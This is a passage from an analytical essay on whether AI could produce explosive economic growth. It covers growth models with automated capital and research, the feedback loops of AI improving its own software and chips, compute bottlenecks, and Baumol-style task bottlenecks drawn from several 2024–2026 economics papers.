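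Fixed natural resources slow this process less than one might expect, because they receive a small share of income, which Trammell and Korinek put below 5 percent. If automation raised capital's exponent from 0.33 to 0.95, technology improving at 1 percent a year would produce annual growth of 20 percent instead of 1.5 percent. If research were automated too, the model would usually still reach a singularity. These results rely on the Cobb-Douglas assumption that the resource share stays small. If other inputs can't easily replace resources, growth eventually slows, though probably after a long period of acceleration.

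Automating research alone has less certain effects, because production would still need people.

Labor's share of income can fall to zero without wages falling. If output rose a hundredfold while labor's share dropped from 60 percent to 3 percent, total wages would be five times as high. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as existing workers, wages end up unchanged once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, existing workers gain overall, although some lose. But wages can fall if natural resources are scarce, or if robots improve so fast that investors move capital out of the equipment that people use.

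Labor's share could also stay above zero if machines could build other machines but people were still needed to produce what consumers buy. Trammell and Korinek treat this as a special case because it requires capital and labor to combine in consumer production exactly as in a Cobb-Douglas function.

They argue that automation would arrive eventually even if machines that could do all human work stayed expensive, because rising wages would make the machines worth buying. With the American figures that Erdil and Besiroglu use, a machine that did an average worker's whole job and lasted as long as other equipment would pay for itself at a price of about $900,000. For growth to become explosive with fixed technology, the machine would have to cost about $17,000. At prices between the two, machines could replace workers profitably without causing explosive growth.

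Trammell and Korinek have become more definite. In the abstract of their 2023 version, they wrote that letting capital replicate itself "typically speeds up" growth. By the September 2025 revision, they concluded that fully automating production would "dramatically raise the growth rate" under a robust range of assumptions. The *Annual Review of Economics* published the paper in 2026. They give no probability that full automation will happen. Based on the arithmetic above, a dramatic rise also seems to depend on machines being cheap.

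### The GATE simulations

Erdil, Besiroglu and seven colleagues built GATE, a model that combines AI development, automation and economic growth, and that users can run under different assumptions. In the model, spending on AI buys chips and research into better hardware and software. These raise "effective compute", the amount of calculation available after adjusting for better software. As effective compute grows, AI can gradually do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and more digital workers can run at once. Their work raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI.

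In the model, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. The model includes diminishing returns to research, physical limits on efficiency, and costs that rise when the planner expands the capital stock too quickly. It leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that, with the default settings, world output grows by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and by more than 30 percent once it can do between 50 and 70 percent. These shares count the tasks AI can do, which may be more than companies use it for.

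They then add three frictions. AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less in it. Investors don't know how much automation is possible. Workers who lose their jobs to AI never move to other tasks. With all three frictions, when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, growth is 12 percent, about the fastest that East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive near full automation.

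Potlogea and Ho had expected the frictions to matter more, and concluded that explosive growth could occur in a wider range of scenarios than they had thought. But they call the model's default forecast, in which the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, extremely unlikely. They treat the model as a source of qualitative lessons.

The investment results are a further reason for caution. The planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. When investors are uncertain and companies can't capture all the benefits of their research, the figure is still about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho think this is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they allow that investors may see something the model misses. The second explanation seems more likely to account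 for most of the gap, given its size. Even the uncertain investors in the simulation expect AI to be able to do at least 30 percent of tasks and see a 50 percent chance that it can do all of them, which real investors can't take for granted.

The simulations therefore show that three particular frictions do not prevent an explosion if more computing power reliably automates more work. They don't test whether the cost of robots or the time companies take to adopt new technology would prevent one, because GATE models neither.

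### How likely it is, and what could delay it

Davidson concluded that explosive growth this century is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also highly plausible. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively gave explosive growth a 30 percent chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. He found some objections partly convincing, including the lack of historical precedent, the lack of explosive growth in any sector so far, diminishing returns to research, and limits to automation. His more recent papers focus on AI that automates research.

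Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (33 to 66 percent) if AI can do nearly all work. They consider any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low. They also estimate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent an explosion. They give five of them 10 to 33 percent: regulation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI too unreliable to deploy widely, and statistics that fail to record the growth. They give the other four 1 to 10 percent: unexpectedly difficult research, a preference for human-made goods and services, the failure of earlier inventions to speed up growth, and physical limits.

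If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them prevented an explosion would be between 9 and 57 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu's overall estimate is higher because they expect the objections to succeed or fail together. For example, if AI is very good at solving problems, it should help overcome several of the obstacles. That is reasonable, but it makes their estimate depend heavily on a judgment about how closely the obstacles are linked.

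They find the objection that automation could be slow more compelling than most, particularly for physical work. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years would mean growth of only 12 percent a year. They reply that 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible transition. Over 40 years, the same rise means average growth of 26 percent a year, and growth should be fastest near the end, when machines take over the last tasks holding back the rest. Their reply holds only if full automation is possible and the total gain is that large. Trammell and Korinek add that AI able to do all computer-based work might find ways to automate physical work.

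The acceleration could start slowly. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the automation of mental work between 2026 and 2030, including displaced workers' search for new jobs. In its most modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

Building things also takes time. Erdil and Besiroglu model a delay between saving and new capital starting work, and say it reduces growth only slightly, but their equations suggest a larger effect. If each machine worker costs $15,000 and the saving and depreciation rates are those used above, an average delay of one year lowers growth from 33 to 25 percent, and three years lowers it to 19 percent. Cheaper machines could make up the difference, but with a three-year delay they would have to cost less than $7,000 per worker. China has sustained growth of about 10 percent and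 reached 15 percent in its best years, so an explosive economy would have to expand its capital about twice as fast as China did at its peak. Erdil and Besiroglu consider that feasible because AI could help with the building.

Governments could restrict large training runs, limit the data AI companies may use, or require human supervision in places such as hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules could hold back growth for decades, because AI's economic and military rewards would be so large and training it keeps getting cheaper. They point out that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got both out, and the government had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

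That example is weaker than it looks. Britain was trying to keep its technology from foreigners while encouraging its use at home, whereas a rule that a doctor must approve every treatment applies to hospitals that the government can inspect. Such rules can slow growth without stopping AI development if they keep people in jobs that the rest of the economy can't do without.

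## The case that AI restarts the acceleration by doing research

AI could also speed up growth by doing research. Better technology makes workers and machines more productive, and AI is a technology that research can improve. If AI systems did that research, each improvement could provide more or better researchers for the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, now say they plan to use their models to develop the next ones, according to Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

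Good's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, because each improvement may also make the next one harder to find.

### The condition for acceleration

The semi-endogenous equation that Jones applied to the whole economy can also describe research on AI software. With A for the efficiency of the software, L for the amount of research labor and δ for the productivity of each researcher, it is

growth rate of A = δ·L^λ·A^(−β)

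As before, λ allows for duplicated effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If a fixed number of people did all the research, each doubling of efficiency would divide its growth rate by 2^β.

Now suppose AI does all the research. The amount of AI labor is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, because software that needs half as much computing lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what happens when one puts L = C·A into the equation:

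growth rate of A = δ·C^λ·A^(λ − β)

Even if nobody adds any chips, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β.

The table shows how much a small difference between λ and β matters, assuming that the first doubling takes one year.

| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
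|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 0.87 years | 1 year | 1.15 years |
| Total time to a thousandfold gain | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Total time to a millionfold gain | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| Total time to infinite efficiency | 7.7 years | Never reached | Never reached |

In the left-hand column, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13 percent less time, and all the doublings together take 7.7 years. In the right-hand column, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^−0.2, or 0.87, so the next takes 15 percent longer.

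Past progress provides a way to estimate which column applies. If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, rising effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty of ideas, which means that

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

This ratio is the returns to research. Above 1, the loop accelerates.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available estimates. Software efficiency, measured by how much computing it takes to train a model to a given level, has roughly tripled each year. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that research effort also tripled each year, which makes the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth 1, the borderline value.

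Other estimates of efficiency growth put the ratio on either side of 1. One study found gains of 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, which gives a ratio of 0.8, while another found tenfold gains from all sources combined, which gives 2.1. These studies measure the computing needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on the computing needed to run one. The record doesn't show whether software research alone would accelerate.

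### Software, hardware and the wider economy

AI could also design better chips, and the extra output from better technology could pay for more research in every field. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine these loops in one model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, where research in one field can also make research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive, by which they mean superexponential, if the combined strength of the technological and economic loops outweighs diminishing returns. They measure that strength using a matrix of each input's effects on the growth of every other input. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number summarizing how strongly the inputs reinforce one another, is above 1.

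Two connected fields can accelerate together even when neither would alone. Suppose AI labor equals computing power times software efficiency, and research on both software and chips is fully automated. A gain in either field then increases the AI labor available to both, and progress accelerates when the two fields' returns to research add up to more than 1. If AI does only part of the research in a field, and people and AI combine as in a Cobb-Douglas function, that field's returns count toward the sum only in proportion to AI's share of the research.

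Chips have had unusually high returns, about 6 by the Moore's Law figures given earlier. Automating just 5 percent of chip research would therefore contribute 0.3. Added to the low estimate of 0.8 for software, that makes 1.1, enough for acceleration. (Transistor density is only a rough proxy for the computing power that a dollar buys.)

Davidson and colleagues' simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, produces a singularity within six years if software research is fully automated and other fields are 5 percent automated. They find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The simulation assumes that AI can do all software research, so it is not evidence about when or whether that will happen.

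Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The chip production loop is close to the self-replicating capital of the previous section. These estimates are based on mathematical work, still forthcoming at the time, by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two economists who also worked on Davidson and colleagues' model, so they are not independent support for that model. The loops that look most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to start, because building a chip factory takes much longer than rewriting a program.

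### How long each round takes

The equations so far treat feedback as instantaneous. In practice, someone has to design, train and deploy a model before it can help design the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

He illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers do all the work of speeding up the computers they run on, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. On computers twice as fast, they would need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and speed would become infinite after four years. This happens only because the doubling times shrink fast enough for infinitely many doublings to fit into four years.

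If every round takes at least some minimum time, efficiency stays finite at every date, however much each round adds, though its growth can still be superexponential. Output also stayed finite in Roodman's example, where each step lasted a generation.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Better software for directing an existing model might take seconds to write, but designing a better way to train one takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI sped up each generation from human to machine speed, and that progress would then settle into a very fast exponential and eventually level off.

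Growth can still accelerate enormously when rounds have a minimum length. Suppose λ exceeds β by 0.2, each doubling needs one round, and no round can take less than a month. The limit would not take effect until efficiency had doubled about 18 times, a gain of more than 250,000-fold in about seven years. After that, efficiency would still double every month. Ord's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust the infinity in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, but not to dismiss the rapid growth before it.

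His analysis also implies that measuring accelerating growth is not enough to show that a singularity is coming. If AI capabilities grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, growth would be superexponential, but whether it led to a singularity would depend on how the process behaved at levels nobody had yet observed.

### Whether today's feedback can sustain itself

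Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough to research to keep AI progress accelerating even if outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power for training, stop growing. In their main calculation, better software produces more capable models, which add to research effort and so improve the software further. It includes the improved ability of each AI system, but not the larger number of systems that efficient software makes possible.

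Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmark tests. Doubling the computing power used for training has raised a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. With returns to research of 1, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency leads to a doubling of research effort. A doubling over 4.5 points works out to about 15 percent more effort per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to sustain the loop, switching to the newer model would have to raise the company's research effort by about 15 percent.

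The actual effect seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026 with its Claude Mythos Preview model, its engineers estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, surveyed a wider group of technical workers, who estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. Labor is also only one input to research, so even if such estimates were correct, total research effort would rise by less than workers' productivity.

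Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appears to be strengthening. That seems the best reading of the evidence, but the margin is thin. If software efficiency has improved tenfold a year rather than threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below their estimate of 9 percent. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If the engineers' fourfold gain had come entirely in the last eight points, the gain per point over that stretch would have been more than 15 percent.

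Other reports from the companies suggest that AI's role is growing. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

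None of these figures measures research progress. The number of lines of code can grow faster than what the code achieves, and OpenAI's figure measures only how much it uses AI. No public data show how large that share was before it grew, so even after a hundredfold rise it may be well below the share that goes to experiments. Both companies sell coding tools and are reporting on their own work.

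Independent tests show more mixed results. In 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then. In July 2026, METR published a test on a real research problem, speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. AI agents found improvements cheaply at first but had nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars. This was a single run, but if the result holds more generally, running more copies of today's agents would add little, because they soon use up the ideas they can find.

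### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. Most proposed improvements to a model fail, and often the only way to find out whether one works is to train a model with it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 on the final training of models it released, and nearly all the rest on experiments. If a company had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might be left waiting for results.

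A computing bottleneck could make the condition for acceleration much harder to meet. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labor and computing combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with that share as labor's exponent, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26 percent. Software research alone would then accelerate only if its returns were above 3 instead of 1, and even the estimate of tenfold annual progress implies returns of 2.1. If computing and labor are harder to substitute for each other than this function assumes, the bottleneck would tighten as AI labor became more plentiful.

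The calculation assumes that better software doesn't reduce the computing each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency halved that computing, the same chips could run twice as many experiments, and the threshold would return to 1. But the most informative experiments may have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, also found that much past progress in AI software helps mainly at large scale, so some improvements might be useless without more chips.

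Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this pattern could result from the companies' own choices. Their computing power has grown quickly, so they have had good reason to look for methods that work well with a lot of it. Researchers with a fixed number of chips might find methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate how easily labor can replace computing in AI research from changes in the relative prices of the two, but their results were inconclusive. An experiment that gave research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing would be more informative, though expensive. Until someone runs one, the bottleneck is a serious objection to an explosion driven by software alone. It is a weaker objection to the slower loops in which AI also improves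 chips and helps pay for more of them.

### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence could grow quickly for long enough to leave people far behind. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he calls this an extraordinary claim and argues that its defenders haven't met the burden of proof. He points out that ideas get harder to find, that one component that resists improvement can hold back an entire system, and that chips are approaching physical limits. Intelligence also hasn't kept pace with hardware. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while performance at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting has improved roughly in a straight line.

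The last point depends on the scale. Chess strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which Ord points out is logarithmic. A player who gains 400 points has ten times the odds of beating a given opponent, so a steady rise in rating is also exponential growth in those odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. The feedback loop depends more on how much additional research a better system can do, which Cunningham and colleagues try to capture with their 15 percent threshold.

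The growing difficulty of finding new ideas doesn't rule out acceleration either, because AI research effort can grow fast enough to compensate. But Thorstad's point about components that are hard to improve is a good reason to doubt that an acceleration would last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls by 45 percent, and even if AI eliminated that process's computing entirely, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven gains to produce "growth spurts" that end unless AI also learns to improve the harder process.

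Thorstad is right that nobody should presume many years of self-sustaining growth, especially when the measured returns to research are so close to the borderline. His argument is weaker against a shorter burst. In the accelerating case above, a thousandfold gain takes less than six years, and even if the process stopped there, AI would be far cheaper to run.

### From faster AI progress to faster economic growth

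An explosion in AI capabilities might not lead to one in economic output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI software, from broad ones, which raise production across the economy. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities. Current training methods work best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for much of programming and mathematics. There is no such check for managing a building site or calming a patient. AI could therefore become very good at improving its own software while the rest of the economy changed little.

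Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term, but that it could spread. A system built to do well on benchmarks might discover how to learn from a few examples or keep learning on the job, and either discovery would make AI useful in many more occupations. Trammell and Korinek also doubt that automating research alone would transform the economy.

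AI could also increase the amount of research while making it less ambitious. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that choose between combining closely related ideas and combining distant ones, which is riskier but can produce larger advances. In the model, AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps competitors replace each invention sooner, which reduces the reward for a radical one. Beyond a certain level of automation, companies may switch to safer, incremental projects. Knowledge may still grow faster because inventions arrive more often, but in some simulations its growth slows. One study cited in the paper found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 percent.

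Growth theory gives a rough idea of how much research an economic explosion would take. In Solow's model, with a capital exponent of 0.4 and a constant workforce, output grows 30 percent a year only if technology improves by 18 percent a year, 15 times the 1.2 percent in the earlier example. With Jones's values of λ = 1 and β = 3, research effort would first have to rise 15-fold and then keep growing three times as fast as technology, or by about 54 percent a year.

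AI might be able to supply that much effort. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the number of virtual researchers Nvidia's chips could run has been doubling about every ten months, which is faster than 54 percent a year. If AI could do every kind of research and computing power kept growing at that pace, research alone could make growth explosive, even if people still did all other work. But the growth in chips would have to be paid for out of rising output, and much research outside software also needs laboratories, clinical trials and field tests, which don't increase just because there are more researchers.

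## The case that tasks left to people hold growth down

A drug company with unlimited AI researchers would still have to wait for its clinical trials. Many growth economists think whole economies work the same way. Output depends on many tasks, most of them essential, so tasks that improve slowly limit how much an economy gains from those that improve fast. This is the strongest economic argument against an explosion in output, because it applies even if AI becomes extremely good at most of what people now do.

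### Baumol's observation

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly, including many services, gain share. Suppose output per worker doubles in factories but not in nursing homes. Nursing homes must still pay enough to keep their staff from leaving for the factories, so care becomes more expensive relative to goods. If people respond by buying only somewhat more goods, a rising share of their spending goes to care. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

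Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter they first circulated in 2017. They suggested that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

Benjamin Jones, one of the three, gave some examples in a review of Davidson's 2021 report. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. Yet the effect on GDP is modest, because corn became so cheap, and farming has shrunk from about half of the American economy to a couple of percent. The number of calculations a dollar buys has also grown explosively, by more than 30 percent a year for decades, but American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed over the same period.

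### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Economists usually describe bottlenecks with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Write ε for the elasticity and Y_i for the output of task i. If all tasks are equally important, total output is

Y = (average of Y_i^r)^(1/r), where r = (ε − 1)/ε

When ε is above one, r is positive, so making a single task infinitely productive makes total output infinite. When ε is below one, r is negative, so an infinitely productive task adds zero to the average and the other tasks determine output. The Cobb-Douglas function is the borderline case, with ε equal to one.

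At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1/(average of 1/Y_i)

The average speed of a journey follows the same rule. If a traveler could cover half the distance instantly, the average speed would only double, because the other half would take as long as before.

Suppose every task starts with an output of 1, and AI then makes output free and unlimited in half of them. The average of 1/Y_i falls from 1 to 0.5, so total output doubles. With 90 percent of tasks automated, total output rises 10-fold, and with 99 percent it rises 100-fold.

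In this calculation, the displaced workers stay idle. If they move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, each remaining task gets twice as many workers at 50 percent automation, 10 times as many at 90 percent and 100 times as many at 99 percent. Total output in those three cases then rises 4-fold, 100-fold and 10,000-fold.

For an automated share f, the gain is 1/(1 − f) raised to the power ε/(1 − ε) if workers stay put, and to the power 1/(1 − ε) if they move. The table shows both gains. The smaller one is for workers who stay put.

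| Share of tasks automated | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.3 or 2.7 | 2 or 4 | 4 or 8 |
| 90 percent | 2.7 or 27 | 10 or 100 | 100 or 1,000 |
| 99 percent | 7.2 or 720 | 100 or 10,000 | 10,000 or 1,000,000 |

Partial automation can therefore raise output only so far, however good the machines are, but that limit rises steeply as the last tasks are automated. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 and workers who move to the tasks that remain, automating the first half of all tasks multiplies output by 4, while going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by another 100.

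A ceiling on output also doesn't rule out explosive growth before output reaches it. At 30 percent a year, output would take about five years to grow fourfold and nearly 18 to grow a hundredfold. Whether growth gets that fast depends on how quickly automation happens.

The formula also reproduces Baumol's observation. Suppose output grows 10 percent a year in half the tasks and 1 percent in the other half, with an elasticity of 0.5. Total output initially grows 5.5 percent a year. As the fast half gets cheaper, its share of spending falls, and growth drops to about 2 percent after 25 years and 1.1 percent after 50.

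### How easily one task can replace another

Much of the disagreement is about ε, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In his exchange with Davidson, Benjamin Jones calculated that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income per person by only 50 percent, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37. Davidson replied that a standard elasticity of two-thirds gives a fourfold rise. Both calculations assume that displaced workers do not move to the remaining tasks. If they did, income per person would rise threefold with Jones's elasticity and eightfold with Davidson's.

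In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones, whose semi-endogenous model appeared earlier, and Christopher Tonetti argue for a lower elasticity between tasks. They cite a review that puts the elasticity between capital and labor at 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity between capital and labor should exceed the one between tasks, because when wages rise, companies can also switch tasks from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti therefore use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks.

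They also look at the share of income that goes to computers. In the American private sector, that share rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computing power grew enormously, but its price fell faster, as expected with an elasticity below one.

That is good evidence about the computers people have had so far, but AI could be easier to substitute for other inputs, and the elasticity may change as AI spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026) models the automation of visual tasks, where a company pays a fixed cost to train a system and then a small cost each time it runs. In the model, the elasticity between labor and AI starts above one and falls below it as automation spreads. The paper projects that automation will reach firms with 60 percent of employment by 2035. Gains could then come easily at first and run into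 bottlenecks later.

### When a singularity is possible

Aghion, Jones and Jones get the same results for full automation as Trammell and Korinek. Growth keeps accelerating if machines do all production, and output can become infinite in finite time if they also do all the research.

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, neither happens while people must do some fixed share of the tasks, even a small one. With a Cobb-Douglas function, a singularity requires only that machines do a large enough share of the work. The models in which output explodes under partial automation therefore depend on tasks being easier to substitute for one another than Jones and Tonetti's evidence suggests.

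Automation can also continue indefinitely without speeding up growth. If machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, growth from automation settles at x/(1 − ε). With x at 2 percent and an elasticity ε of 0.3, that is 2.9 percent a year. People end up doing a tiny share of the tasks, but growth stays constant because each year's automation removes the same proportion of the bottlenecks, and it accelerates only if x rises.

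### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how fast that fraction has changed. They used official productivity data for American private business from 1950 to 2023, and for agriculture, computers, cars, retail and software. There are no statistics on how many tasks machines perform, so they had ChatGPT's research tool list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each was automated in each decade.

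By this count, machines did about a third of private-sector tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Automation therefore helped mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would not have happened.

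Jones and Tonetti call the measurement of tasks "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. If tasks were automated only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The paper is also preliminary. The February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), put the minimum gap across sectors at 5 points. The March version puts it at 3, although it defines the gap slightly differently.

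They then simulate the future. Companies switch a task to machines once machines are cheaper, and spend part of their output on research. Better ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly, which leads to more automation, output and research. In the model, ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated.

If machines improve at their historical pace, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is then 13 percent higher than under constant growth. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that an earlier version of this projection put output in 2040 just 4 percent higher. Daron Acemoglu expects even slower growth, forecasting less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over a decade.

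In the long run, growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. But the two paths look the same for about 75 years, so an explosion would become visible only around 2100. Balsinde (2026) reports in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a February seminar, that income under full automation becomes infinite after about two centuries.

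The second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead over people has grown by 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Slides that Jones presented in May 2026 show growth reaching 13 percent in an updated version of this scenario.

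The two simulations use the same elasticity, and bottlenecks delay the explosion in both. The delay lasts decades or centuries, depending on how fast machines improve.

The slow simulation is also closer to an explosion than it looks. In the intermediate case, where the share of tasks left to people shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, long-run growth is

Φ·n/(1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly the feedback loops reinforce one another. If Φ is 1 or more and population is growing, economic growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95, which with population growth of 1 percent gives eventual economic growth of 19 percent a year. With population growth of 0.3 percent, closer to what the UN expects for the rest of this century, it would be under 6 percent. If the true Φ were about 5 percent higher than their estimate, growth would explode instead of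 settling at a steady rate, so the slow simulation is much more informative about the next few decades than about what comes after them.

### Why past inventions did not speed up growth

In a companion essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects bottlenecks to delay most of the gains. American growth stayed roughly steady as electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers spread. One explanation is that these inventions kept growth from slowing, and AI may do the same. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

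The same reasoning applies within a job. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and Jones points out that they earn more, since reading scans is only part of their work. Self-driving cars show how long the last few tasks can take to automate. Twenty years after driverless vehicles completed a desert race run by the American military's research agency, people still do most of the driving.

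Jones and Tonetti also calculate the effect of AI making all cognitive work free at once. Assuming that this work accounts for a third of GDP and that the elasticity is 0.3, they get a gain of only 18 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar figure from the published version of Jones's essay, a 19 percent gain from automating half of all inputs. The blog's author, managing editor of the journal that published the essay, concludes that AI's effect on growth will probably look modest for a decade or two.

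These figures are surprisingly low partly because, in the calculation, displaced workers do nothing. If everyone in cognitive work took up the remaining manual tasks and did them as well as the people already doing them, Jones and Tonetti's formula would give a gain of 48 percent instead of 18. Most accountants would not make good electricians right away, so the short-run gain is probably nearer 18 percent. Over decades, people retrain, young people choose other careers and companies build more equipment, all of which would raise the gain further.

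### Whether the past is a guide to the pace

Coey accepts Jones and Tonetti's account of past growth but doubts that much can be learned about AI from it. He mainly objects to the structure of their model, which an economist could have written ten years ago. In the model, a new idea improves machines on every task in a fixed pattern, but real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, because that is where the profits are. The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI that improves itself. And AI could change the research process, for example by making it easier to combine earlier discoveries, in which case past returns to research would be a poor guide to future returns.

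The point about bottlenecks is the best of these. Baumol's effect makes tasks expensive when their productivity grows slowly, which increases the reward for automating them but doesn't make them easy to automate. Companies have had the same incentive in nursing and construction for decades, and people still do most of that work.

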